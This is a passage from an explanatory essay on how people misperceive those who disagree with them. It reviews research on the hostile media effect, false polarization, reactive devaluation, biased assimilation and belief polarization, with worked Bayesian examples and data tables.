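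The comparison between the two faults is less certain because it depends on how they were described. It is easier to say that people are "not thinking clearly" than that they are "willing to harm others". If the descriptions of low intelligence were milder, people would be expected to rate their own side in the same order as their opponents, which they did, though Hartman and colleagues argue that a difference in wording would not explain this. The gap between the two ratings was still between about a quarter and half a point larger for opponents than for people's own side, so the wording probably doesn't explain everything.

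The third study used a sample meant to represent the country, but the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,350 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Opinion polls have also given conflicting answers. In a Pew poll, 55 per cent of Republicans said Democrats were more immoral than the average American, but only 36 per cent said they were more unintelligent. Among Democrats, 47 per cent said Republicans were more immoral and 38 per cent said they were more unintelligent. In an Axios poll that offered a list of adjectives, both parties chose "ignorant" for their opponents more often than "evil".

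In the second study by Schwalbe and colleagues, 17.5 per cent of Trump supporters and 13.4 per cent of Clinton supporters said that the average person on the other side was very or extremely evil. In the first study, Trump supporters rated the other side especially low on patriotism compared with their own side, and Clinton supporters rated the other side especially low on compassion. These findings fit Ichheiser's expectation that people would see both intellectual and moral defects in those who disagree with them.

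### Disagreements about paintings

People can see those who disagree with them as biased even about art, which they usually say is a matter of opinion. *Seeing the subjective as objective* (Cheek, Blackman and Pronin, 2021) reports seven experiments in which participants judged paintings and then encountered people who agreed or disagreed with them. Participants thought that those who disagreed were less objective and more influenced by things like conformity or money. Their own artistic preferences felt as objective to them as their political ones.

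Reminding participants that they considered taste a matter of opinion reduced this effect but did not remove it. People can say that there is no right answer and still suspect the motives of anyone whose answer differs from theirs. If this happens with paintings, when little is at stake, political hostility is not needed to explain why people call their opponents biased, though it may well make them more likely to do so.

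### Different beliefs and false ones

Molnar and Loewenstein (2026) argue in *The misery of misbelief* that people mind a belief that differs from theirs mainly when they are convinced it is false. In four studies with 2,027 American adults, they tried to separate the effect of a belief being different from the effect of its seeming false. Some participants recalled a time when somebody held a different belief from theirs, while others recalled a time when somebody held an incorrect one. Those who recalled an incorrect belief reported having been more upset.

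However, the two groups had probably remembered different kinds of disagreement. In an article about the research, *The difference between ‘agree to disagree’ and ‘you’re wrong’* (2026), Molnar and Loewenstein describe one participant who disagreed with someone about whether couples should live together before marriage, and another whose friend believed that soda and fast food were harmless. The second participant might have been more upset because the friend's health was at risk.

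To deal with this, the researchers gave everyone the same stories and changed only a few words. *FALSE and FURIOUS* (Molnar and Loewenstein, 2020), an early presentation of the project, quotes one about a neighbour called Jill, who takes down her banners supporting the mayor after reading that he is corrupt. The reader knows from a very reliable source that the article is fabricated. One version ends with the reader and Jill having "different beliefs" about the mayor, and the other with Jill having "incorrect beliefs". People were more disturbed when they read "incorrect". Since everyone knew that the article was fabricated, the comparison measures the effect of drawing attention to the mistake, or of using a harsher word, and not the whole effect of thinking that someone is wrong.

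In another of the studies, people read an invented social media post that contradicted their view on a subject like climate change or policing. The more confident they were that the author was wrong, the more disturbed they felt and the more inclined they were to avoid or block the author. Confidence that the author's belief merely differed from their own did not predict avoidance. But people were less able to imagine having someone with different beliefs as a partner or relative, even if they did not think those beliefs were false.

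Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that false beliefs are upsetting because they can lead to harmful decisions, threaten the feeling of sharing one reality with other people, and may seem to show that the person who holds them is biased or irrational. A naive realist will draw that conclusion about others more often, because she counts more disagreements as mistakes. Anna can treat Ben's view as a different opinion if she thinks the manager's remark could be taken in two ways, but if she thinks it was plainly a snub, she will think he is mistaken about what happened in front of him and wonder what is wrong with him.

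## How news, opponents and peace offers are misjudged

Suppose a third colleague, Priya, writes the minutes of Anna and Ben's meeting and records that the manager "deferred further discussion of the delay". Anna thinks this covers up a snub, while Ben thinks the manager was only keeping to time and that the wording makes her sound evasive. Each compares the minutes with what seem to be the plain facts and sees any difference as bias, so Priya may annoy them both even if she chose the wording because it favoured nobody.

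Partisans on opposing sides often judge the same news coverage to be slanted against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In 1980, *Time* printed letters from two readers about one article on Ronald Reagan. One reader called it a "slick hatchet job", and the other asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed him.

### Six reports on the Beirut massacre

In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon, after Israeli forces had moved into West Beirut. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students six American television reports, 36 minutes in all, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of these students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel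 22 per cent of the responsibility, and the pro-Arab students 57 per cent. Their average answers about the coverage were:

| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
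| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The coverage as a whole can't have been biased both for and against Israel, so at least one side was wrong, but the other could have been right. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question. Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding that the pro-Israeli students were right, because Americans who call themselves neutral may lean towards Israel without realising it. Also, only the less knowledgeable neutrals shared the pro-Israeli students' view, while the better-informed ones fell about midway between the two sides. Only an independent analysis of the reports could show whether, and which way, they leaned.

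Partisans who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab students). They may have known of more facts that the reports left out. But they also felt more strongly about the conflict, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or strength of feeling made the difference. The researchers gave a 16-question quiz to measure knowledge objectively, but it was difficult to score because some of the facts were disputed.

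### Different content or a different standard

Vallone and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that partisans agree about what a report contains but apply different standards of fairness, because each treats their own view as the neutral point. If a report implies that Israel bore 40 per cent of the responsibility, a student who thinks the true figure is 22 per cent will find the report 18 points too harsh, while one who thinks it is 57 per cent will find it 17 points too lenient.

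The other explanation is that the two sides disagree about what the report contains. The students watched the same 36 minutes but gave very different percentages of favourable and unfavourable references. Perhaps they paid more attention to attacks on their own side, or remembered those attacks better because nobody on the programme answered them.

When the researchers statistically adjusted for the content that students reported, the two sides still disagreed strongly about bias, so they had apparently applied different standards as well. But an estimated percentage of favourable references is only a rough measure of what a student noticed, so some of the remaining disagreement could have been about content.

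It is also unclear whether the students noticed different things or only classified them differently, since "favourable" is itself a judgment. Vallone and colleagues doubt that the difference was only in labelling, because each side expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against it, and partisans would presumably prefer to think that neutral viewers would side with them. But someone who already thinks a report is unfair has good reason to expect it to mislead others, so this prediction may follow from the belief that the report is biased and not be separate evidence of what the students saw.

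Researchers haven't settled on one explanation. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* lists three common ones: partisans classify the same material differently, remember different parts of it, or apply different standards. Litovsky's small study, *(Mis)perception of bias in print media* (2021), suggests that a general impression also contributes. Her 102 participants saw less bias when they judged specific aspects of a newspaper article with the text in front of them than when they judged the whole article without it. Judging the whole article first also made them see more bias in its parts.

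### How strong the effect is

People don't always think the news is against them. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 per cent said the media had generally been fair. But of those who thought the media had favoured a candidate, 89 per cent said it was not their own. After the election, the researchers showed people campaign articles and found no consistent hostile media effect. Few of these participants had strong feelings about either candidate, and most no longer cared about the election. The researchers then looked for an issue that aroused stronger feelings, and recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student groups. Their 1985 results therefore show how large the effect can be rather than its usual size.

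Krismer's preregistered master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), combined 46 comparisons from 23 studies in which opposed groups judged the same material. The groups differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If both groups' ratings followed bell curves of equal width, two randomly chosen opponents would differ in the expected direction about 68 per cent of the time. The 1985 study had the largest difference, 2.24 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 94 per cent.

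Krismer found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies, but the newer studies tended to find smaller effects. The 1985 study, the only one from before 2001, may account for part of that trend.

Sometimes both sides agree which way a report leans and disagree only about how far. Krismer analysed these cases separately and found an average difference of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 for the original hostile media effect. The two figures did not differ significantly once he corrected for the number of tests he ran. An earlier analysis of 34 studies had found a stronger effect among people who were more involved in the issue, but Krismer found no such pattern. He criticises the earlier analysis for its statistical methods and for including surveys that didn't show everyone the same report.

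It can be reasonable to distrust an outlet that has been unfair before. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, tried to allow for this in two online experiments with 817 and 819 people, one about police conduct and the other about Covid rules. Partisans thought neutral coverage was biased when it came from an outlet on the other side, even after the researchers accounted for partisans' existing beliefs about the outlet and the content. But this had little effect on how willing they were to share the news.

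### Imagining what opponents think

People also misjudge what their opponents believe. They tend to overestimate how many others share their views, but once they know that someone is on the other side, they often underestimate how much that person agrees with them. False polarization means overestimating how far apart two groups' views are.

Robinson and colleagues studied it using a case from 1986, in which a car struck and killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he fled from a group of white men in Howard Beach, New York. At Stanford, 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students read the same one-page summary. They then rated how true 14 statements were, including that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic. Two of the statements were neutral, and the researchers turned the ratings of the other 12 into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores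 for interpretations that were harder on the pursuers and easier on Griffith. Students also estimated how the liberals and conservatives in the study would answer:

| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Liberals' estimates | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Conservatives' estimates | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Neutral students' estimates | 74 | 33 | 41 |

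All three groups thought the gap was at least four times as large as it was. All of them, including the conservatives themselves, were especially wrong about conservatives. Conservatives expected their own side to average 37, but none of the 20 scored that low. Liberals also overestimated how far their own side leaned, and only 7 of the 23 were as hard on the pursuers as liberals expected the average liberal to be.

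The neutral students made the largest error, so hostility towards the other side can't be its only cause. Robinson and colleagues think that people expect partisans to base their view of the facts on their politics. Someone who expects this of conservatives will predict that they favour the pursuers on every detail of the case, though real conservatives may find that some details don't support their side.

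People think political ideology influences their own answers less than other people's. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated its influence at 4.2 for themselves, 5.1 for other liberals and 5.5 for conservatives. Conservatives rated it at 3.7 for themselves, 5.4 for other conservatives and 5.7 for liberals. People with the objectivity illusion therefore seem to have some doubts about their own allies too.

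The size of the error depends on the question. In another of the researchers' studies, 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students rated their sympathy for women in six stories about abortion. The two sides differed by 2.0 points, but pro-choice students had expected a difference of 3.3 and pro-life students 3.7. When other students considered whether restricting abortion would lead to more use of birth control and more adoptions, the sides were 37 points apart on average, more than either had expected (32 and 26 points).

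These were small samples from one university. Students may also have pictured the most typical conservative they could imagine, although the researchers had asked for an average. And the comparison relies on people having described their own views accurately, which they might not have done if they wanted to appear moderate.

Later research suggests that the error is common. Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012) cite a series of studies in which people exaggerated political differences, including Sherman and colleagues' work on affirmative action. They also describe one possible cause unrelated to politics: sorting things, even shades of colour, into categories makes the categories seem more different. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, by Chambers, Baron and Inman, reports that partisans exaggerated their disagreements most over the values central to their own side. Someone who opposes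 abortion to protect life, for example, may underestimate how much supporters of abortion rights care about protecting life.

### Peace plans with the names changed

People who overestimate how much they disagree with their opponents may see little point in looking for a compromise. They may also think less of a compromise because their opponents proposed it. Psychologists now call this reactive devaluation, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses it as a barrier to ending conflicts.

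Researchers can test for reactive devaluation by giving everyone the same proposal and changing only its supposed author. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) did this with real plans from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated a plan that Israel had written less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

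People may also react this way to their own government. When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish (inclined to compromise) at the time, Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought it was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians. Arabs thought the same proposal was relatively bad for Arabs and good for Jews.

These results show that the author's name affects how people judge a plan, but not whether people marked it down because it came from an adversary or marked it up because it came from their own side. Comparing ratings under the two labels gives only the difference between those ratings.

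### When it makes sense to discount an offer

The fact that an adversary made an offer is evidence about its contents. Peace plans are long and often vague, and few readers can work out what each clause would mean in practice. An adversary who wrote the plan probably thought it would be good for their own side, and in a dispute over land or security, that may well make it worse for yours.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this could reasonably make. In an invented example, you initially think a plan is equally likely to be good or bad for your side. You also think that your adversaries would put forward a plan like this with probability 0.3 if it were good for you and 0.6 if it were bad. Once you learn that they wrote it, the probability that it is good for you is:

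(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.33

You therefore have good reason to be warier of it, even though the words are the same. The participants in these studies may have reasoned in roughly this way. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had given them false information about the author.

The author should matter less as the terms become clearer. Suppose an expert you trust reads the plan and tells you it is good for your side, and that experts say this about 90 per cent of good plans and 10 per cent of bad ones. The probability that it is good then rises to about 0.82 if your adversaries wrote it and 0.90 if you know nothing about the author. It should also matter little that an adversary wrote the plan when both sides would gain, as with a plan to share flood warnings. People make a mistake when they reject a clear offer that would benefit them because they assume that anything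 good for the other side must be bad for theirs.

A reader can also count the author's name twice. Maoz and colleagues' third study examined whether people devalue a plan partly because the author changes what they take its terms to mean. For example, "security arrangements" could suggest joint patrols if one government wrote it and a permanent occupation if the other did. Using the author to interpret a vague phrase is reasonable, but a reader who doesn't notice doing this may treat the hostile meaning as something she found in the text, and as fresh evidence that the author is hostile. In the example, counting the name twice would lower the probability that the plan is good for you from 0.33 to 0.20.

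Naive realism makes it easy to discount a peace plan twice because of its author. People who mistake their interpretation of the plan for the plan itself won't realise that the author's name has already influenced how they read it. But a lower rating alone doesn't show that people discount offers too heavily. Researchers would also need to know what people believed about the author beforehand and how clear they found the terms.

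### From a charge of bias to a fight

People who think their opponents are biased may also give up on talking to them. Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, argue that this perception can make a conflict escalate. Two people who disagree each think the other is biased and so act more aggressively, which makes each look even more biased to the other.

The first link is between disagreeing with people and thinking they are biased. According to Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, the early studies in the series looked at how people's judgments varied with how much they disagreed. It is therefore unclear which came first, since someone may reject a view because she already distrusts the person who holds it. The study of invented blog posts from the 2016 election provides better evidence because it randomly assigned each reader a post for or against their candidate.

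Kennedy and Pronin also found that perceived bias statistically accounted for the link between disagreement and a more combative response. This fits the spiral, but the same result could arise if people who were already angry both called their opponents biased and wanted to fight them. To test whether perceived bias itself makes people more combative, the researchers led people to see an adversary as biased, and those people responded more combatively.

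In another test, people who responded combatively seemed more biased to others and less deserving of cooperation. For example, if Anna stops discussing the meeting with Ben and complains to the manager's boss, Ben may take the complaint as proof that she has a grudge. She may then take his anger as proof that he is protecting his promotion.

In two related experiments, people read descriptions that presented terrorists as either rational and objective or irrational and biased. Those who read that terrorists were irrational were more likely to favour military action and less likely to favour diplomacy. The difference seemed to depend on whether people thought terrorists could reason, not on how people felt about them.

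People who believe an opponent can't reason can sensibly prefer force, because talking to someone who can't reason is less likely to work. But people form this belief too easily, since disagreeing with someone is often enough to make him seem biased. They may also infer too much from it. A biased opponent can still respond to an offer, and people regularly reach agreements with sellers and employers who they know are looking after their own interests.

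The experiments support the individual links in what Kennedy and Pronin call the "bias-perception conflict spiral" better than they support the spiral as a whole. To see whether a conflict keeps growing, researchers would have to follow the same opponents through several rounds. Some quarrels probably stop after the first round because the opponents have to keep working together or one of them apologises.

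## How shared evidence can push beliefs apart

A famous experiment on the death penalty suggested that looking at the same evidence can push people who disagree about a fact further apart, though most people would expect it to bring them closer.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 strong supporters of capital punishment and 24 strong opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it does not. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted it, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither side always had the better study. Students saw each study's result first, and then its details, some criticisms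 and the replies. They rated the studies, and how far their own views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
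| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Both groups thought more highly of the study that agreed with them. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes. Both groups also said they had moved further towards the view they started with, which is called polarization. The evidence for biased assimilation has held up much better than the evidence for polarization.

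The criticisms seem to have mattered. When students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving in the direction of that result. After reading the rest, supporters said the study had made them more supportive and opponents said it had made them less so, whichever result it reported. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and so judge them weaker. A supporter may be right about every fault she finds in the opposing study, but she is less likely to notice that she never looked for faults in the study she agreed with.

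*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) treats this kind of selective evaluation as the most typical form of partisan bias and focuses on cases where people are generally unaware of it.

### Asking people how much they have changed

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, which is hard to judge about oneself. A student who had just found one study convincing and the other shoddy might infer that her opinion had grown stronger, even if it had not changed since the first survey.

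Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation, and polarization in the attitude changes people reported. In an appendix, Guess and Coppock (2020) describe repeating the original experiment online with 118 people. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points towards it, and opponents 3.1 points away from it. But they add that no replication has found polarization by measuring attitudes before and after people saw the evidence.

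That statement presumably describes group averages, since some individuals do polarize. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence only infrequently makes people with moderate views more extreme. They distinguish this from a shift from a neutral to a moderate opinion, which they say is better described as "articulating a position".

A before-and-after comparison still can't show what people would have thought without the evidence. To find that out, researchers have to give different evidence to randomly chosen groups. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, did so in three experiments. In one, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage and then said what it should be. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, their answers changed as follows:

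| | Two videos for an increase | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of an increase | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters of an increase | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

The groups moved by different amounts, but always in the direction of the videos they had watched.

Another experiment used updated versions of the 1979 materials and had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Each person read two reports, which could favour deterrence, count against it or be inconclusive. Reading two reports in favour rather than two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Among supporters, each report against deterrence also lowered support for the death penalty by about a third of a point. Their support was already near the top of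 the scale, which might have hidden a backlash but couldn't have caused this fall.

The closest test of the 1979 claim that mixed evidence polarizes people compares those who read one report from each side with those who read two inconclusive reports. The conflicting reports raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment, though the estimate for supporters was imprecise. If mixed evidence polarized people, belief should have fallen among opponents.

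In the remaining experiment, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people received evidence on gun control soon after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016. The evidence hardly affected the policies people preferred, except that evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had supported them. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was small enough to be due to chance.

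Averages like these can hide a minority whose views move against the evidence. After one pair of opposing minimum-wage videos, people's answers were more spread out than after neutral videos (a standard deviation of $4.28 compared with $2.77). Some people may have moved away from the position of a video they disliked, or some may just have responded more strongly than others. The other opposing pairs increased the spread much less. Guess and Coppock also accept that people might react differently in a heated argument than when reading a dry summary of research.

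Other studies have reported backlash, sometimes called the backfire effect. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false claim, for example about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, could strengthen belief in it. When Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran 36 versions of that experiment on different issues, they found a backfire in only one. However, a correction about vaccines made people who were wary of them less willing to be vaccinated, and a second study repeated that result. So backfire can happen, but it seems to be rare. The title of Coppock (2016), *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, summarizes the effects of political persuasion in 20 survey experiments. The experiment with videos of the Minneapolis shooting, in which each party moved slightly towards the other's claims, fits the same pattern.

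People can judge evidence this unevenly without polarizing, apparently because their beliefs don't closely follow their ratings of it. They can call a study poor and still be influenced by it. If beliefs did follow ratings closely, a death penalty supporter who starts at odds of 4 to 1 that it deters murder might double those odds after reading the study she likes and reduce them by only a quarter after reading the one she dislikes. She would end at 6 to 1.

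### Remembering a guess as a fact

The studies in these experiments had clear conclusions, even if people disagreed about their quality. Much of what people learn about each other is less clear. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the manager dislikes Tom, and Ben puts it at 40 per cent. Over the next month, the manager copies them both on messages to Tom that could be rude or just brief.

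In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) model people who interpret ambiguous signals using their current beliefs and then remember only the interpretation. One of two possibilities is true, and a clear signal points to the true one with probability p, which is greater than a half. Some signals become ambiguous before anyone sees them, equally often whichever possibility is true. An ambiguous signal is therefore no evidence either way, and an ideal reasoner would ignore it. The people in the model instead take it as a sign of whatever they already think more likely, and remember it as if it had been clear.

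Let p be 2/3. A clear sign of dislike then doubles the odds that the manager dislikes Tom, because it is twice as likely if she does, and a clear sign of goodwill halves them. Anna starts at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. She reads the first short message as curt and remembers a curt message, so her odds double to 3 to 1. Ben reads the same message as friendly, and his odds halve. After three messages, they have reached these probabilities:

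| Ambiguous messages so far | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Anna is now at 12 to 1. A colleague who remembered that the messages could be taken either way would still be where he started. Anna is also much harder to persuade now. At the beginning, one clear sign of goodwill would have persuaded her that the manager probably had nothing against Tom. Now it would take four, and she would count any short message that arrived in the meantime as evidence against the manager.

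Clear signals don't necessarily correct the mistake in the long run. Suppose the manager really does dislike Tom, and half of all signals are ambiguous. A third of all signals will then be clear signs of dislike, and a sixth will be clear signs of goodwill. Ben also counts the ambiguous half as goodwill, so two-thirds of the signals he remembers support his belief, as he would expect if he were right.

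When p is 2/3, Ben can stay wrong forever if more than a quarter of signals are ambiguous. In general, the share must exceed (p − 1/2)/p. Fryer and colleagues prove that above this threshold, two people who start on opposite sides and see the same signals may approach certainty in opposite conclusions. The probability of this approaches one as the share of ambiguous signals approaches 100 per cent. The two may also end up agreeing, though not necessarily on the truth. An ideal reasoner who remembered which signals were ambiguous would almost surely reach the truth.

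Guessing what an ambiguous message means is often sensible. If Anna has to answer one straight away, she should rely on her best guess about the manager's mood. Her mistake is to later treat that guess as new evidence about the manager, much like the reader who counts the author of a peace plan twice. A naive realist is especially likely to make this mistake because she doesn't realise that she guessed, and believes she simply received three curt messages.

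The result is less dramatic when evidence comes in degrees, as with estimates of a quantity. Fryer and colleagues model people who shift each reading towards their current belief before averaging it in. If a person's initial uncertainty is as large as the error in a single reading, her starting belief keeps half the total weight however many readings she sees. Two such people would only ever resolve half of their original disagreement.

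### Six summaries on each of two topics

To test whether people behave like this, Fryer and colleagues asked 608 Mechanical Turk workers whether the death penalty deters murder and whether human activity causes global warming. Participants read six short summaries of real research on each topic. Earlier testers had rated two as clearly for the claim, two as clearly against it and two as in between. Participants rated what each summary showed on a scale from −8 to 8, and gave their own opinion before and after reading.

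People interpreted the summaries in line with their opinions. Interpretations differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite extremes of opinion. This fits the model, but it would also fit an ideal reasoner who uses background knowledge to interpret an unclear text.

According to the paper, over half of the participants (55 per cent) polarized, meaning that they moved further from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics. On each topic separately, 33 per cent did. When movement is measured from the midpoint of the scale instead, the figures are 23 per cent for climate change and 31 per cent for the death penalty. Some of these people may simply have given a slightly different answer the second time, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything. Opinions as a whole became significantly more spread out on climate change,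 but not on the death penalty.

Other details fit the model poorly. Opinions affected readings of the clear summaries about as much as readings of the ambiguous ones, although the researchers warn that distances on the scale are hard to compare. The effect also came mostly from summaries people agreed with. Strong believers exaggerated how far a favourable summary supported them, but they interpreted unfavourable ones much as other people did. The researchers also didn't ask participants later whether they remembered that a summary had been ambiguous, even though forgetting this is what drives beliefs apart in the model. The experiment shows that people's opinions affect how they interpret evidence, but it is only weak evidence that they then count the interpretation as new support for those opinions.

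### When ideal reasoners move apart

Polarization doesn't always involve a mistake. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) imagine Alice and Bob glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. They agree White is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing White and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob believes Jones is playing White and concludes that Jones is stronger.

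As a hypothetical example, suppose the stronger player is ahead 80 per cent of the time. Alice is 90 per cent sure that Smith has White and starts with a probability of 0.60 that Smith is the better player. Bob is 90 per cent sure that Jones has White and starts at 0.40. By Bayes' rule, seeing White ahead should move Alice to 0.81 and Bob to 0.19. If someone then tells them that Smith has White, Alice should rise to 0.86 and Bob to 0.73. They had moved apart because they held different background beliefs about who had White, which they could settle by asking.

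Jern and colleagues prove that ideal reasoners' beliefs can't move in opposite directions if the reasoners agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. For them to diverge, background beliefs have to affect what the evidence means, as beliefs about who has White do, and not only how likely the hypothesis was to begin with. Even in situations that allow divergence, it occurred in only about 5 to 12 per cent of cases when the researchers chose the probabilities at random.

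Jern and colleagues offer two ways the students in 1979 could have polarized without reasoning badly. In one, each student thinks that most experts disagree with her and that research is unreliable when the experts are wrong. She can then take two conflicting studies as a sign that the experts are wrong and she is right. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and an opponent's falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

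This explanation probably doesn't fit the actual students. Lord and colleagues had asked them whether research supported their views, and chose students whose answers to that and the other questions were consistent. So a supporter probably thought the research was on her side. She probably expected experts to agree with her too, although that is a separate question. If each student instead expects the experts to agree with her, the same calculation brings the two sides closer together, to 0.69 and 0.31.

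The other explanation needs less unusual assumptions. The students may have had views about how strongly the death penalty deters murder, from very weakly to very strongly, but were asked only whether it is an effective deterrent. A study that finds a very strong effect and one that finds a very weak effect both count against a moderate effect. A supporter who had thought a fairly weak effect was possible now gives most weight to a very strong one, so their belief that the death penalty is an effective deterrent rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Jern and colleagues don't claim that either explanation is correct, only that the 1979 results can't rule them out. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

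People can also diverge on several issues at once. In an example from Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, two people wonder whether liberal or conservative policies are better on the economy and on immigration. Before they see any evidence, their probabilities are:

| Which policies are best | Liberal-leaning person | Conservative-leaning person |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both issues | 3/8 | 1/8 |
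| Liberal on one, conservative on the other | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Conservative on both issues | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Both then learn that the right answers go together, which rules out the mixed combinations. The liberal-leaning person already thought "liberal on both" was three times as likely as "conservative on both". That ratio hasn't changed, so she now gives "liberal on both" a probability of 3/4. Her confidence in the liberal policy on each issue has therefore risen from 5/8 to 3/4. The other person's confidence in the conservative policy has risen by the same amount, although they both understood the evidence in the same way and remembered it correctly.

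This depends on each person leaning the same way on both issues, and on evidence that connects the issues without indicating which side is right. The divergence lasts only if further evidence can never distinguish the truth from every alternative. Otherwise, both people would eventually reach the truth. Danenberg also discusses an earlier proof about questions whose answers fall on a single ordered scale, such as how strong an effect is. It shows that one piece of evidence can't move one ideal reasoner's beliefs up the whole scale and another's down it. The death penalty example is consistent with this, because the supporter also becomes slightly more inclined to think the effect is very weak.

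It can be hard to tell whether people have diverged reasonably. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can strictly rule out ideal reasoning, because a critic can always suppose that participants had background beliefs nobody measured. Researchers can weaken that objection by asking about those beliefs in advance. If Alice and Bob still disagree as much after learning who has White, their assumptions about the colours didn't cause the disagreement.

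### Trapped priors

In a 2021 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggested that some beliefs are so strong that evidence against them ends up reinforcing them. He calls these trapped priors, and his main example is a phobia. Someone who is terrified of dogs spends an hour locked in a room with a calm Rottweiler. Her experience depends partly on the dog and partly on her expectations, so she mistakes a playful jump for an attack and leaves with another memory of a terrifying dog. Alexander thinks political zealots may similarly hear something sinister in even their opponents' harmless statements.

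This is close to the model of Fryer and colleagues, but it applies to evidence that other people would find clear. Alexander also gives emotion a role, drawing on a theory that when an experience is too frightening, the brain gives less weight to incoming information, so expectations dominate. He suggests this could be why therapists treat phobias gradually, for example by starting with pictures of dogs for someone who fears them, and wonders whether a similar approach might work for political beliefs.

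But a strong expectation isn't enough to trap a belief. Suppose the woman expects the dog to be frightening at 9 out of 10, and its behaviour merits a 1. If her expectation gets nine-tenths of the weight, her experience comes out at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. That is less frightening than she expected, so her fear should fall a little each time. For it to stay the same or grow, something else has to go wrong. She might remember only that the dog was "terrifying" and forget the degree, as people in Fryer and colleagues' model forget that a signal was ambiguous. Or the panic of being locked in might become another bad memory of dogs. Alexander says only that the way people combine evidence with expectations may be slightly off. He also doubts that beliefs really reach a point where no evidence could change them, and thinks that overwhelming evidence might free most trapped priors.

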